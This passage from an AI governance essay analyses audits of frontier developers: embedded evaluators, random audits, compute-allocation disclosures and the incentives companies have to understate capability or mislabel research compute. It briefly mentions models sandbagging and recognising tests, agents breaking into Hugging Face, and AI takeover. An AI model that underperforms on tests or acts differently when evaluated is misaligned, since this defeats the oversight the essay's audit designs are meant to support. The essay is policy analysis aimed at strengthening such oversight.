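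Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, observe waiting periods before moving between companies and audit firms, and use standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies, but their main recommendations do not name a preferred model. Some of the co-authors work at METR or Apollo Research, both of which could gain work from more auditing. This makes the warning that the two highest levels are out of reach more persuasive, because it limits what the auditors can promise.

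### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is the most ambitious attempt so far to examine several developers at once. It covered February and March 2026 and assessed the risk of losing control of AI systems, rather than whether companies had reported capabilities honestly. But a capability audit would need a similar procedure.

METR negotiated agreements with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies then gave it access to their best internal models, non-public information about alignment and controls, and details of how staff used the models. METR could run its own tests, so it did not have to accept the companies' scores. It presumably still relied on each company to identify its most capable model.

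METR wrote a private report on each company as well as the public one, according to its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026). Companies can therefore share evidence they would not want a rival to read. However, the public saw only part of what METR wrote, and a regulator would need the private reports to set a ration for one company.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how an auditor can handle evidence that it cannot publish. For a pilot report from summer 2025, Anthropic gave METR the full draft and the redacted one. METR (2025) asked for further non-public evidence and received it in writing and in conversation. It also commented publicly on the redactions, which gave readers an outsider's opinion on passages they could not see.

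When METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, Anthropic was about to revise the text. METR published one review of the late April version and another that accounted for the expected changes, with an appendix on the differences between them. It also promised another review if the final changes affected its opinion. This makes it harder for a company to correct a weak argument quietly and then present the auditor's approval as if it had also applied to the original version.

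METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), however, applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it does not cover Claude Mythos Preview. By the time METR published the review on 8 May, Anthropic had been using an early version of Mythos internally for more than ten weeks. METR stated this limit openly, but the case shows that an accurate audit can leave out a company's strongest model.

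### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are meant to close this gap. In the past, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late: some of the worst risks arise while the company is using a model internally, many depend on the company's controls as much as on the model, and models increasingly recognise tests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so long before the stage of development at which a final test would have taken place.

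In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step and committed Anthropic to them without waiting for other companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes evaluators with employee-like access, who could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

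A developer would find it much harder to understate its capabilities to people with that kind of access. They would hear researchers discussing the strongest model and could see whether the company had tested it for an afternoon or a month. They would also shorten the observation lag.

The two companies have since kept these promises to different degrees:

| Date (2026) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
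| September | Pledged employee-like access and named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator | Pledged to match Anthropic |
| October | Began giving a METR team employee-like access on or before the 15th | Said it was finalising contracts with assessors |
| November | METR published its assessment of AI acceleration at Anthropic | Signed agreements with four assessors on the 16th |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with several other organisations. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

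OpenAI's first phase includes Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement gives them less access than employees have. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. He hopes the company will use the pilot as a step toward fuller access.

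How evaluators should be paid remains unsettled. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but the companies give it model access and free usage. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may meet that standard because it is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but a harsh finding could still damage a valuable partnership. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing commercial ties of this kind.

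A central pool like Gujarat's would remove the payment problem if developers paid into it and someone else chose the evaluators. Nonprofits that use their own funds already come close to this, but their budgets limit how much they can check. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the evaluators lack a viable business model.

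Evaluators also need specific claims to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them, with the results made public. The proposal concerns models that secretly subvert their developers, but it could be adapted to claims about capability. A regulator would have to specify which claims companies must make, because a claim that automation is "moderate" is too vague to test against a company's records, unlike a claim that AI leads 26% of its research.

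### Unannounced audits

Even an embedded team cannot examine everything, and the timing of its checks affects what it finds. In Gujarat, plants knew when their regular auditors would arrive and could run their filters harder that day, but the repeat checks came without warning.

Random audits also cost less than scheduled ones. Suppose three developers report every quarter and an audit always exposes an understated report. If the developers know the audit schedule, each can understate in the quarters when it won't be audited, so the regulator needs to audit all three every quarter, or 12 times a year. It could do fewer audits if companies had to keep copies of old models for later testing. If the audits are random, the regulator only needs to make the chance of an audit exceed each developer's cut-off, (G − R)/(G + F).

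With invented gains and a lost commercial benefit (R) of $0.5 billion for each developer, the cut-offs are as follows:

| Research gain from understating (G) | Audit chance needed per quarter, $6 billion penalty | Audit chance needed per quarter, $1 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | 35% | 87% |
| $2 billion | 19% | 75% |
| $1 billion | 7% | 50% |
| Average number of audits a year, all three | 2.4 | 8.5 |

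With the large penalty, two or three unannounced audits a year can deter as much as 12 scheduled ones. With a fine like California's, the reduction in audits is much smaller, and it disappears if the audits are unreliable. When an audit finds only half of the understated reports, the regulator must double every figure in the table. With the small fine, even quarterly audits would then fail to deter the two developers with the most to gain.

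Duflo and colleagues prefer moderate penalties with a moderate chance of an audit to the very rare audits and enormous penalties that these figures might seem to favor. They argue that the law usually limits the penalties a regulator can impose, and that when a great deal depends on a single audit, corrupting the auditor becomes both easier to arrange and more valuable.

The regulator must also decide where to look. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo et al., 2026) suggests treating this as a Stackelberg security game. In this model, a defender first commits to a plan for dividing limited resources among several targets, usually by setting the probability of covering each. The attacker sees the probabilities, but not where the defender will be on a given day, and attacks the target with the highest expected gain. Security agencies have used such models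 to schedule patrols at Los Angeles airport and to place air marshals on flights.

Kim and colleagues would use the method to assign reviewers to areas such as coding, medicine and law. It adapts easily to a developer deciding which capability to understate. Suppose that auditors can examine one area each quarter, and that the developer gains $4 billion if it hides its progress in AI research, $2 billion if it does so in cyber or $1 billion in biology. It gains nothing if the auditors examine the area where it is hiding progress. If they examine an area with probability c, and the developer gains g when progress there stays hidden, hiding it is worth (1 − c)g on average.

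| Audit plan | AI research | Cyber | Biology | Developer's best average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 33% | 33% | 33% | $2.7 billion, from AI research |
| Always the most tempting area | 100% | 0% | 0% | $2 billion, from cyber |
| Best random mix | 67% | 33% | 0% | $1.3 billion, from AI research or cyber |

The best mix makes the developer indifferent between the two most tempting areas. Moving auditors from one to the other would only make the neglected area more attractive. Biology gets no audits because hiding everything there would still be worth less than the $1.3 billion available elsewhere. A regulator that feared biological weapons more than lost research time would value biology more highly, and the model allows the regulator and the developer to value the same target differently.

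The plan works even if the developer learns the probabilities, which is useful because employees would notice what the auditors usually ask for. But the regulator has to know roughly what each kind of concealment is worth to the company. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that estimating these values is a major open problem, and so is allowing for reviewers who make different kinds of mistakes. Their plan is a research proposal that they have not tested on AI audits.

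The model also assumes that nobody warns the developer which area will be tested next. An outside auditor who has to request access to an AI system gives that warning by making the request. An embedded team could start a test without notice, unless the company insists on watching the team work.

### Trade secrets

Anthropic and OpenAI worry that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the talks. One measure under discussion would have company employees observe the evaluators, and another would bar evaluators from working at two companies at once.

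The same sources said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had written in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that the sources' description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserves the right to approve reports by new firms while the relationship develops. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over whole reports, but that it removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

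Companies are reasonably concerned that leaked training methods could speed up their rivals. But the same details may be the best evidence of how capable a model is, as with much of what Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system could summarise it for them. The public would get a shortened report, while the company's board and sometimes regulators would get the full one. That might be enough for a reallocation rule, because the regulator needs to know whether a model has passed the trigger, and publishing the answer would reveal very little about how the company built the model. But rivals that had slowed down in return would have to trust the auditor's answer without seeing the evidence.

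### Access that a company can withdraw

Current evaluators depend on developers for access. METR lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations on its website, and describes 19 of them as partnerships with the companies concerned. The other three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR earns no fee that a company could threaten to withhold, but a company that disliked METR's findings could end most of METR's work on its models by refusing further access.

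Employees may also become reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with independent assessors. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the dispute could discourage the informal conversations that make embedded access valuable.

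Supporters of voluntary access can point out that people would notice if a company withdrew it. Anthropic has publicly announced METR's role, so ending its access after a disagreement would alarm regulators and perhaps customers. Publicity protects less well against smaller restrictions, because the public might not notice if a company delayed answering requests, narrowed the scope of the next assessment or left the evaluators out of a few meetings. Evaluators could partly counter this by publishing a list of what they asked for and did not receive, if their contracts allow it.

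A legal right of access would be stronger. Amodei's November principles would require embedded evaluators, which would stop a company from dismissing them for an inconvenient result. A requirement would also let a regulator treat a refusal of access as a violation without proving that the company was hiding anything.

### Relying on one evaluator

Much already depends on METR, which works inside Anthropic, has an agreement with OpenAI, produced the *Frontier Risk Report* and measured GPT-5.6 Sol. Using one evaluator makes it easier to compare companies, because METR can apply the same methods to all of them. But if those methods miss a kind of sandbagging, every company could use it to understate its capabilities without being detected.

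The new agreements with other organisations reduce this risk less than one might expect from their number. SecureBio cannot replace METR in evaluating research automation, and Goodfire's expertise is in how models work internally rather than how much research they can do. Banning evaluators from serving two companies at once would protect trade secrets but would require several separate teams with METR's expertise, which may not exist yet.

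Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the US board that supervises the accountants of public companies. It could withdraw accreditation from an evaluator that did poor work. Such a body would take time to build, but evaluators could start checking one another before it exists. A second team could repeat a random fifth of METR's tests on saved copies of the same models, as the engineering colleges did with the readings in Gujarat.

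## Allocation rules that leave less to gain from a low report

Even when two evaluators repeat each other's tests, the developer keeps more research chips if both estimates of its model's capabilities come out low. A regulator could remove that reward by leaving capability scores out of the allocation rule. The regulator would instead limit what companies do with their computing power, and each company would report how it used its chips.

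Treaty negotiators have also preferred to restrict activities they can check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* The columnist doubts that AI offers anything as visible as an atmospheric test, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Checking how a company divides its compute requires access to its records.

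### Dean and Larsen's four steps

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes what those records could look like. The reporting part of the proposal, called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, has four steps.

First, the company logs every job its chips run. The log records the job's size in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour), the kind of work, who started it, the type of chip and the time. For a research job, the log also links to the code, the data, any AI agent that started the job and any agents the job started. For customer use, it also records the model, the amount of text processed and whether the company later trains on the result.

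Second, the company classifies the jobs and adds them up. Its chips differ in power, so it converts them into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. AI systems and staff then separate capabilities work from everything else. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly, as anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training, and running models to support any of these. The company also estimates how much compute was idle, for instance in spare machines or new racks not yet switched on.

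Third, the company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. It explains its method and how it converted between chips, gives an error rate, and lists any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work, each chosen with probability proportional to the compute it used. Dean and Larsen would start by making the disclosure part of the framework that SB 53 already requires, then move it as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial reporting.

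Fourth, an independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

A company could publish these figures without slowing down. The second half of the proposal shifts the compute, as in this example:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking customer use for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, mainly safety | 4% | 11% |
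| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 66% consists of 64% for research and 2% for customer use that the company then trains on. Of the 46 percentage points that leave capabilities work, 32 go to paying customers, so the company can recover some of the cost.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) made the same proposal a day later on the AI Futures Project's blog. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (the very rapid progress that could follow once AI automates its own research) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to put a more durable policy in place. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

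### The reward for mislabelling

As with any fixed share, a developer that reports low capability gains no extra research chips (G is zero) and loses the commercial benefit R, so it does best to report its full capability even if nobody checks.

A developer can instead gain by misreporting how it uses its chips. If the hypothetical developer with 100,000 chips starts from Dean and Larsen's percentages, the limit takes 46,000 chips out of research. At the earlier value of $50,000 a chip, that costs it $2.3 billion. By secretly recording 6,000 research chips under other headings, it would recover $300 million of this.

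Mislabelling also doesn't hurt sales the way a low score does. Customers pay for capable models but have little reason to care how a company divides its chips, so R is close to zero. The payoff condition then becomes p < G/(G + F). For 6,000 chips, the cut-off for p is about 5% with a $6 billion penalty but more than 99% with a $1 million fine, so a compute rule enforced only by California's fine would give companies a strong reason to cheat.

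The case for the rule rests on p, because auditors should find it much easier to catch a mislabelled chip than a weak test. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that people can verify now or soon. French researchers could expose false headcounts because employers had filled in payroll records for another purpose. An AI company similarly has electricity bills, customer invoices and network records. If it claimed to use 51% of its compute for customers but really used 19%, it would have to explain why it had so little customer traffic.

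### Where research compute could go missing

Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors have to check that the compute they can see is being used as the company claims, and that the company has no other compute. The second check is harder to complete because even a perfect audit of the log wouldn't reveal chips that are missing from it.

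The loopholes include leaving chips out of the log, recording research under another heading, doing research on someone else's chips, and drawing research benefits from work that really does serve customers. Dean and Larsen point out that using outside compute and misclassifying research can both happen without explicit deception. Staff who have to meet a target will tend to interpret an unclear definition to suit themselves.

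Dean and Larsen therefore want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company does neither of these things. A regulator can punish a false statement much more easily than a generous reading of a definition. They accept that executives might still lie, or that a group of employees might deceive the executives, but they expect a chief executive who is liable for the figures to check them carefully first.

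The random sample of 30 projects tests the labels with little effort. Suppose that after the shift, the developer labels the research on 11,000 of its 100,000 chips as non-capabilities work, but 10% of it is really capabilities research. The chance that the sample includes at least one mislabelled project is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If only 2% is mislabelled, the chance is about 45% in any one disclosure, but it exceeds 99.9% over six months of fortnightly disclosures. A reader still has to recognise the project from the developer's own description. The sample also covers only one category, so it would not reveal research hidden among customer services or idle machines.

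How much a company can gain by mislabelling its work depends on how capabilities work is defined. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that still slows progress when companies reframe their work to avoid it, and that reasonable experts would apply similarly. The simplest definition counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Companies would then gain nothing by relabelling a project, but they would also lose the freedom to use their remaining compute for safety research or customers.

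Westover and Sheffield propose exemptions for such work, but suggest dropping those for narrow safety research and narrow product development if they prove too hard to judge. They would rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than miss one that is useful for capabilities. They also ignore activities that need little compute. This keeps the auditor's job manageable but leaves out good ideas that need hardly any chips to test.

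Technical methods for checking workloads could help, but how ready they are depends on who is checking. David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the tools for verifying a treaty between countries that distrust each other are not ready to deploy. An auditor inside a US company can read its code and question its engineers, so a domestic rule could start with less developed tools.

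Even a domestic auditor would need to look at individual jobs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which also deals with international agreements, argues that verifying totals, such as the split between training and inference, is not enough. Companies might divide or modify jobs to disguise them. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think cloud providers could probably detect this with the information they have.

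### What a 6% error would allow

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then be under strong pressure to get around it. They argue that additional audit measures could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure.

The importance of this figure depends on what it is a share of. If the error is 6% of the research compute that the company reports, a developer limited to 20% could really use 21.2%. If it is 6 percentage points of the company's total compute, the developer could reach 26%, which is 30% more research compute than the rule allows. On that second reading, a strict limit suffers more than a mild one:

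| Limit on capabilities work | Actual share with a 6-point error | Extra research compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 30% |
| 15% | 21% | 40% |
| 5% | 11% | 120% |

A regulator that wanted to keep everyone below 20% could set the limit at 14% as a safety margin. This would control the overall pace, but it would put companies that obey the rule at a disadvantage, because an honest company would do its research with 14% of its compute while a dishonest one used 20%, or 43% more.

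Even so, a company that cheated to reach 26% would have given up about three-fifths of the research compute it had at 66%. Capability tests are much less precise, as METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show, and producing that range required no cheating on the report.

### Rules that use other records

Dean and Larsen's limit is one of several designs meant to slow development. The first row of the table shows the capability trigger for comparison.

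| Rule | What the developer reports | What it could gain by misreporting | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger | Test scores | More research chips | Evaluators with access to its strongest model |
| Limit on capabilities work | How it divides its compute | More research chips | Auditors with access to job records |
| Fixed minimum shares for customers and safety | Compute spent on each | More research chips | Auditors with job and sales records |
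| Published safety research | Code and results | Little, unless it can hide the useful parts | Anyone who reads the work, plus auditors for redactions |
| Only models at least nine months old may assist AI research | When training ended and which jobs are AI research | A better research assistant | Auditors with access to job records |
| Limit on assessed risk | Evidence on capabilities and safeguards | Permission to go faster | Outside risk assessors |
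| Capability-based tax on deployment | Capability and amount of customer use | Lower tax | Anyone who can test the released model |

Fixed minimum shares, such as the AI Futures Project's 70% for customers and 25% for safety, give a company the same reason to mislabel capabilities work as a direct limit does. The two rules differ mainly in what the company has to prove. Under a limit, it has to show that a project is not capabilities work, while under a minimum share it has to show that enough compute reached customers or safety researchers. Compliance with a minimum share is probably easier to confirm, since customers can say what they received.

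Publishing safety research makes its label matter less, because rivals would see any capability gains. A company's best remaining option is to argue that the valuable parts are too sensitive to publish. The AI Futures Project would let auditors see the full records behind any redaction and instruct them to make sure that capabilities advances are published. It also describes an alternative without publication, in which auditors estimate how much the safety work would improve the company's main models and adjust the minimum share to match. Because this alternative depends on a judgement of capability, it would again give the company a reason to play down its findings.

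#### Old models for new research

The nine-month rule depends on when a model finished training. Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends both apply only to models that are more capable by some standard, so someone must first judge capability. The AI Futures Project's version applies to every model, and a low score would not shorten the wait.

The rule also encourages earlier disclosure. A company that cannot yet use its new model for research can still sell it, so the public may get the model before the company's own researchers do. Outsiders could then test the model before the company used it to develop a successor.

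The rule's main weakness is that a company gains most from breaking it when progress is fastest. In an invented example, an old model lets researchers work 1.3 times as fast as they would without AI, and a new one 1.5 times. Over nine months, a company that secretly used the new model would gain 1.8 months of unassisted work. If the figures were 1.5 and 3 times, it would gain 13.5 months. The same widening gap between models means that the rule slows development most when a fast takeoff makes it most dangerous, which the AI Futures Project sees as an advantage.

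Auditors also can't enforce the nine-month rule by checking dates alone. Lifland points out that they would have to make sure no internal job runs a restricted model. They would also have to check that the company isn't using a model it has released to customers, or another company's model, to do its AI research. These checks require a nearly complete account of the company's compute, so the rule would need much the same logs as Dean and Larsen's limit.

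#### Risk estimates and taxes

Limiting assessed risk comes closest to what regulators care about. The regulator would combine several outside assessors' estimates, using the same weights for every company. The AI Futures Project gives an example that allows each of three companies a monthly risk of existential catastrophe of about 1%. If all three stayed at that limit for 18 months, the combined risk would be about 42%, so even this limit would be permissive.

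A company could earn more freedom by adopting real safeguards, which no compute rule rewards, but also by persuading the assessors that its model is weaker than it is. As with a single capability trigger, a small change in an estimate near the limit could be worth billions of dollars. The estimate also involves far more judgement than a test score, so an assessor might find it hard to defend a figure against a company that knew its systems better. The AI Futures Project warns that a government could abuse that discretion to punish a company it disliked, which would be difficult under a compute limit that applied equally to all.

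In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof proposes the deployment tax to slow the loss of jobs. It would apply to customer use of the more capable models. A low score would reduce the tax, but the company has the usual commercial reason not to understate the model's capabilities, since it has to sell the same model. Customers and rivals can also test the model.

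By itself, though, this tax would make a reallocation rule harder to enforce, because chips would earn less outside research. If the tax takes $10,000 a year from each chip that serves customers, the extra value of a chip in research rises from $50,000 to $60,000, and the value of keeping 40,000 chips there rises from $2 billion to $2.4 billion. felipecalerof would avoid part of this problem by also restricting research. The restrictions are a hard limit on total research compute, a progressive tax below that limit, and a separate limit on single training runs in case companies evade the other two.

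### Why compute is an imperfect measure of danger

A fixed limit takes the same share of compute from a company with harmless models as from one with dangerous models. It also allows more research in absolute terms as effective compute grows. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips every year, and better algorithms double what it gets from each chip. The effective compute behind its research then quadruples every year. After a cut from 66% to 20%, the company would regain its original research power in about ten months.

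Without the limit, the company would have been further ahead by then, so the limit still delays progress. But the delay is shorter than a 70% cut suggests, because each step up in capability requires multiplying the compute, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes. The real delay might exceed ten months, since researchers with fewer chips would also find better algorithms more slowly.

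That last effect is a reason to limit research compute as a whole instead of only large training runs. felipecalerof estimates that the final training run uses only about 10% of research compute. If a regulator blocked that run but left the rest alone, researchers could keep improving their algorithms and use all the improvements at once when training resumed. Lifland calls these unused improvements a software overhang and adds that other countries could steal them in the meantime.

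#### What has changed since 2025

Many laws instead use compute to decide which models deserve attention. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) criticises SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act for treating compute as a proxy for risk, even though a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large one.

Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind made a more technical case in 2025. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, took 90% to 99% of training compute. More compute then reliably meant a more capable model. Since then, developers have found other ways to improve models, and the writers identified three problems with adding up training compute:

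- Some compute counts for much more than the rest. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a difficult science test where GPT-4o had scored 48%, although the extra reasoning training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.
- Some of it escapes the count. A small model can learn from a large one, but regulators often count only the compute that trained the small one.
- Tools can improve a finished model without any further training.

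The 2026 proposals answer the second objection fairly well. Dean and Larsen count a company's compute as a whole, so the large model, the small one, the data they generate and the experiments behind them all come under capabilities work. Epoch AI and its co-writers had themselves suggested regulating whole organisations to avoid disputes over what counts as training. Counting all of a company's compute matters more now that AI agents do part of the research, because a count of one model's training would leave out the compute they use.

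The first objection still applies, because a company with a limited ration will use it on whatever improves its models most per chip, so average returns will rise under the limit. The third also applies, since engineers can build better tools with few chips. But a ration, unlike a threshold, can work even if compute doesn't predict how capable a model is. It works if less compute means slower progress, which even critics of thresholds mostly accept.

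#### Counting the compute used for tests

A standard for counting compute also has to avoid discouraging safety work, especially evaluations. Thorough elicitation uses a lot of compute, and the most effective method against sandbagging involves training the model on the tested task. If the standard defines capabilities work as anything with a capabilities benefit, an auditor might count that training. Testing would then use up part of the company's research ration, giving the company a new reason to test weakly even though its score no longer affected the ration.

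A regulator could exempt tests that an independent evaluator requests, and give the evaluator control of any model trained for those tests. This would prevent the company from keeping the improved model and calling its training a test.

### Letting capability evidence adjust the limit

A mixed rule could set a default compute limit and use capability evidence to tighten or loosen it. This would address the main weakness of a fixed share, but it would bring back some reward for a low score. The size of that reward would depend on how far the evidence can move the limit.

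The developer with 100,000 chips and a $6 billion penalty loses $0.5 billion in commercial benefit if it understates the capabilities of a model on sale, but only $0.05 billion if the model is internal.

| How far evidence can move the limit | Research gain at stake | Cut-off, model on sale | Cut-off, internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points of total compute | $0.25 billion | Never pays | 3% |
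| 10 points | $0.5 billion | Never pays | 7% |
| 40 points | $2 billion | 19% | 24% |

If evidence can move the limit only between 15% and 20%, a developer would lose more by understating a product's capabilities than it could gain in research. Internal models still need checking, but a small chance of discovery is enough to deter understatement. The drawback of a narrow range is that a cut from 20% to 15% might be far too little if models suddenly became much more dangerous, so the regulator would need a separate emergency power.

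The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) illustrates the risk of a large step in safety requirements. It proposes that companies spend a quarter of their compute on safety once a model reaches 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more as capability rises further. The 25% figure comes from nuclear plants, which often spend 20% to 30% of their capital costs on safety. ptd admits that this is much weaker than the compute-based plans but thinks companies might accept it. A developer with 100,000 chips that already used 5% of them for safety would have to move another 20,000 to safety at the threshold. If those chips all came from research, the developer could gain $1 billion by reporting a score of 204.

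The rule would also take effect late. ptd gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 169 and assumes, for simplicity, that the danger doubles every five points. On that assumption, the danger would double about seven times before the rule took effect.

Lifland describes a looser arrangement, in which regulators adjust the limit in response to broad observations without announcing the conditions in advance. A developer cannot aim to stay just below a threshold it does not know, but it can guess that strong results will lead to a stricter limit, which is the ratchet effect again.

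#### Whose evidence counts

The regulator could set the same limit for every company, based on the industry's average score. On the earlier sliding scale, each point of capability lowered a company's limit by 2,000 research chips. If the limit depends on the average of three companies, one that understates its score by a point gains only about 670 chips, worth $33 million, and its two rivals gain the same. That makes cheating alone much less attractive. But if all three understate by a point, each gains the full 2,000 chips, and none has a reason to expose the others.

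Companies would also need a measure that works across the industry. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pre-training has fallen over time and has called on other companies to do the same. A regulator might use such figures to tell whether the whole field was speeding up, even if they are a poor basis for setting one company's ration.

The default limit can also reduce what a developer gains from a low report. Suppose the regulator lets a company use 10% of its chips for capabilities research, and raises this to 20% if the company lets outside evaluators test its strongest model thoroughly and shows that its safeguards are adequate. A developer that refused a thorough test would give up 10,000 research chips, worth $500 million. Under a capability trigger, the same refusal could let it keep more research chips.

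For this to work, the regulator must reward the quality of the test and the safeguards, whatever the score. If it treated a low score as proof that few safeguards were necessary, a developer could again earn research compute with a weak model, or with one that only looked weak. The regulator could reduce that danger by requiring basic safeguards from every company that wants the larger share. It could also tighten the limit after events that developers cannot easily play down, such as serious incidents or a sharp rise in the scores of released models. Released models, however, may be months behind the ones companies use internally.
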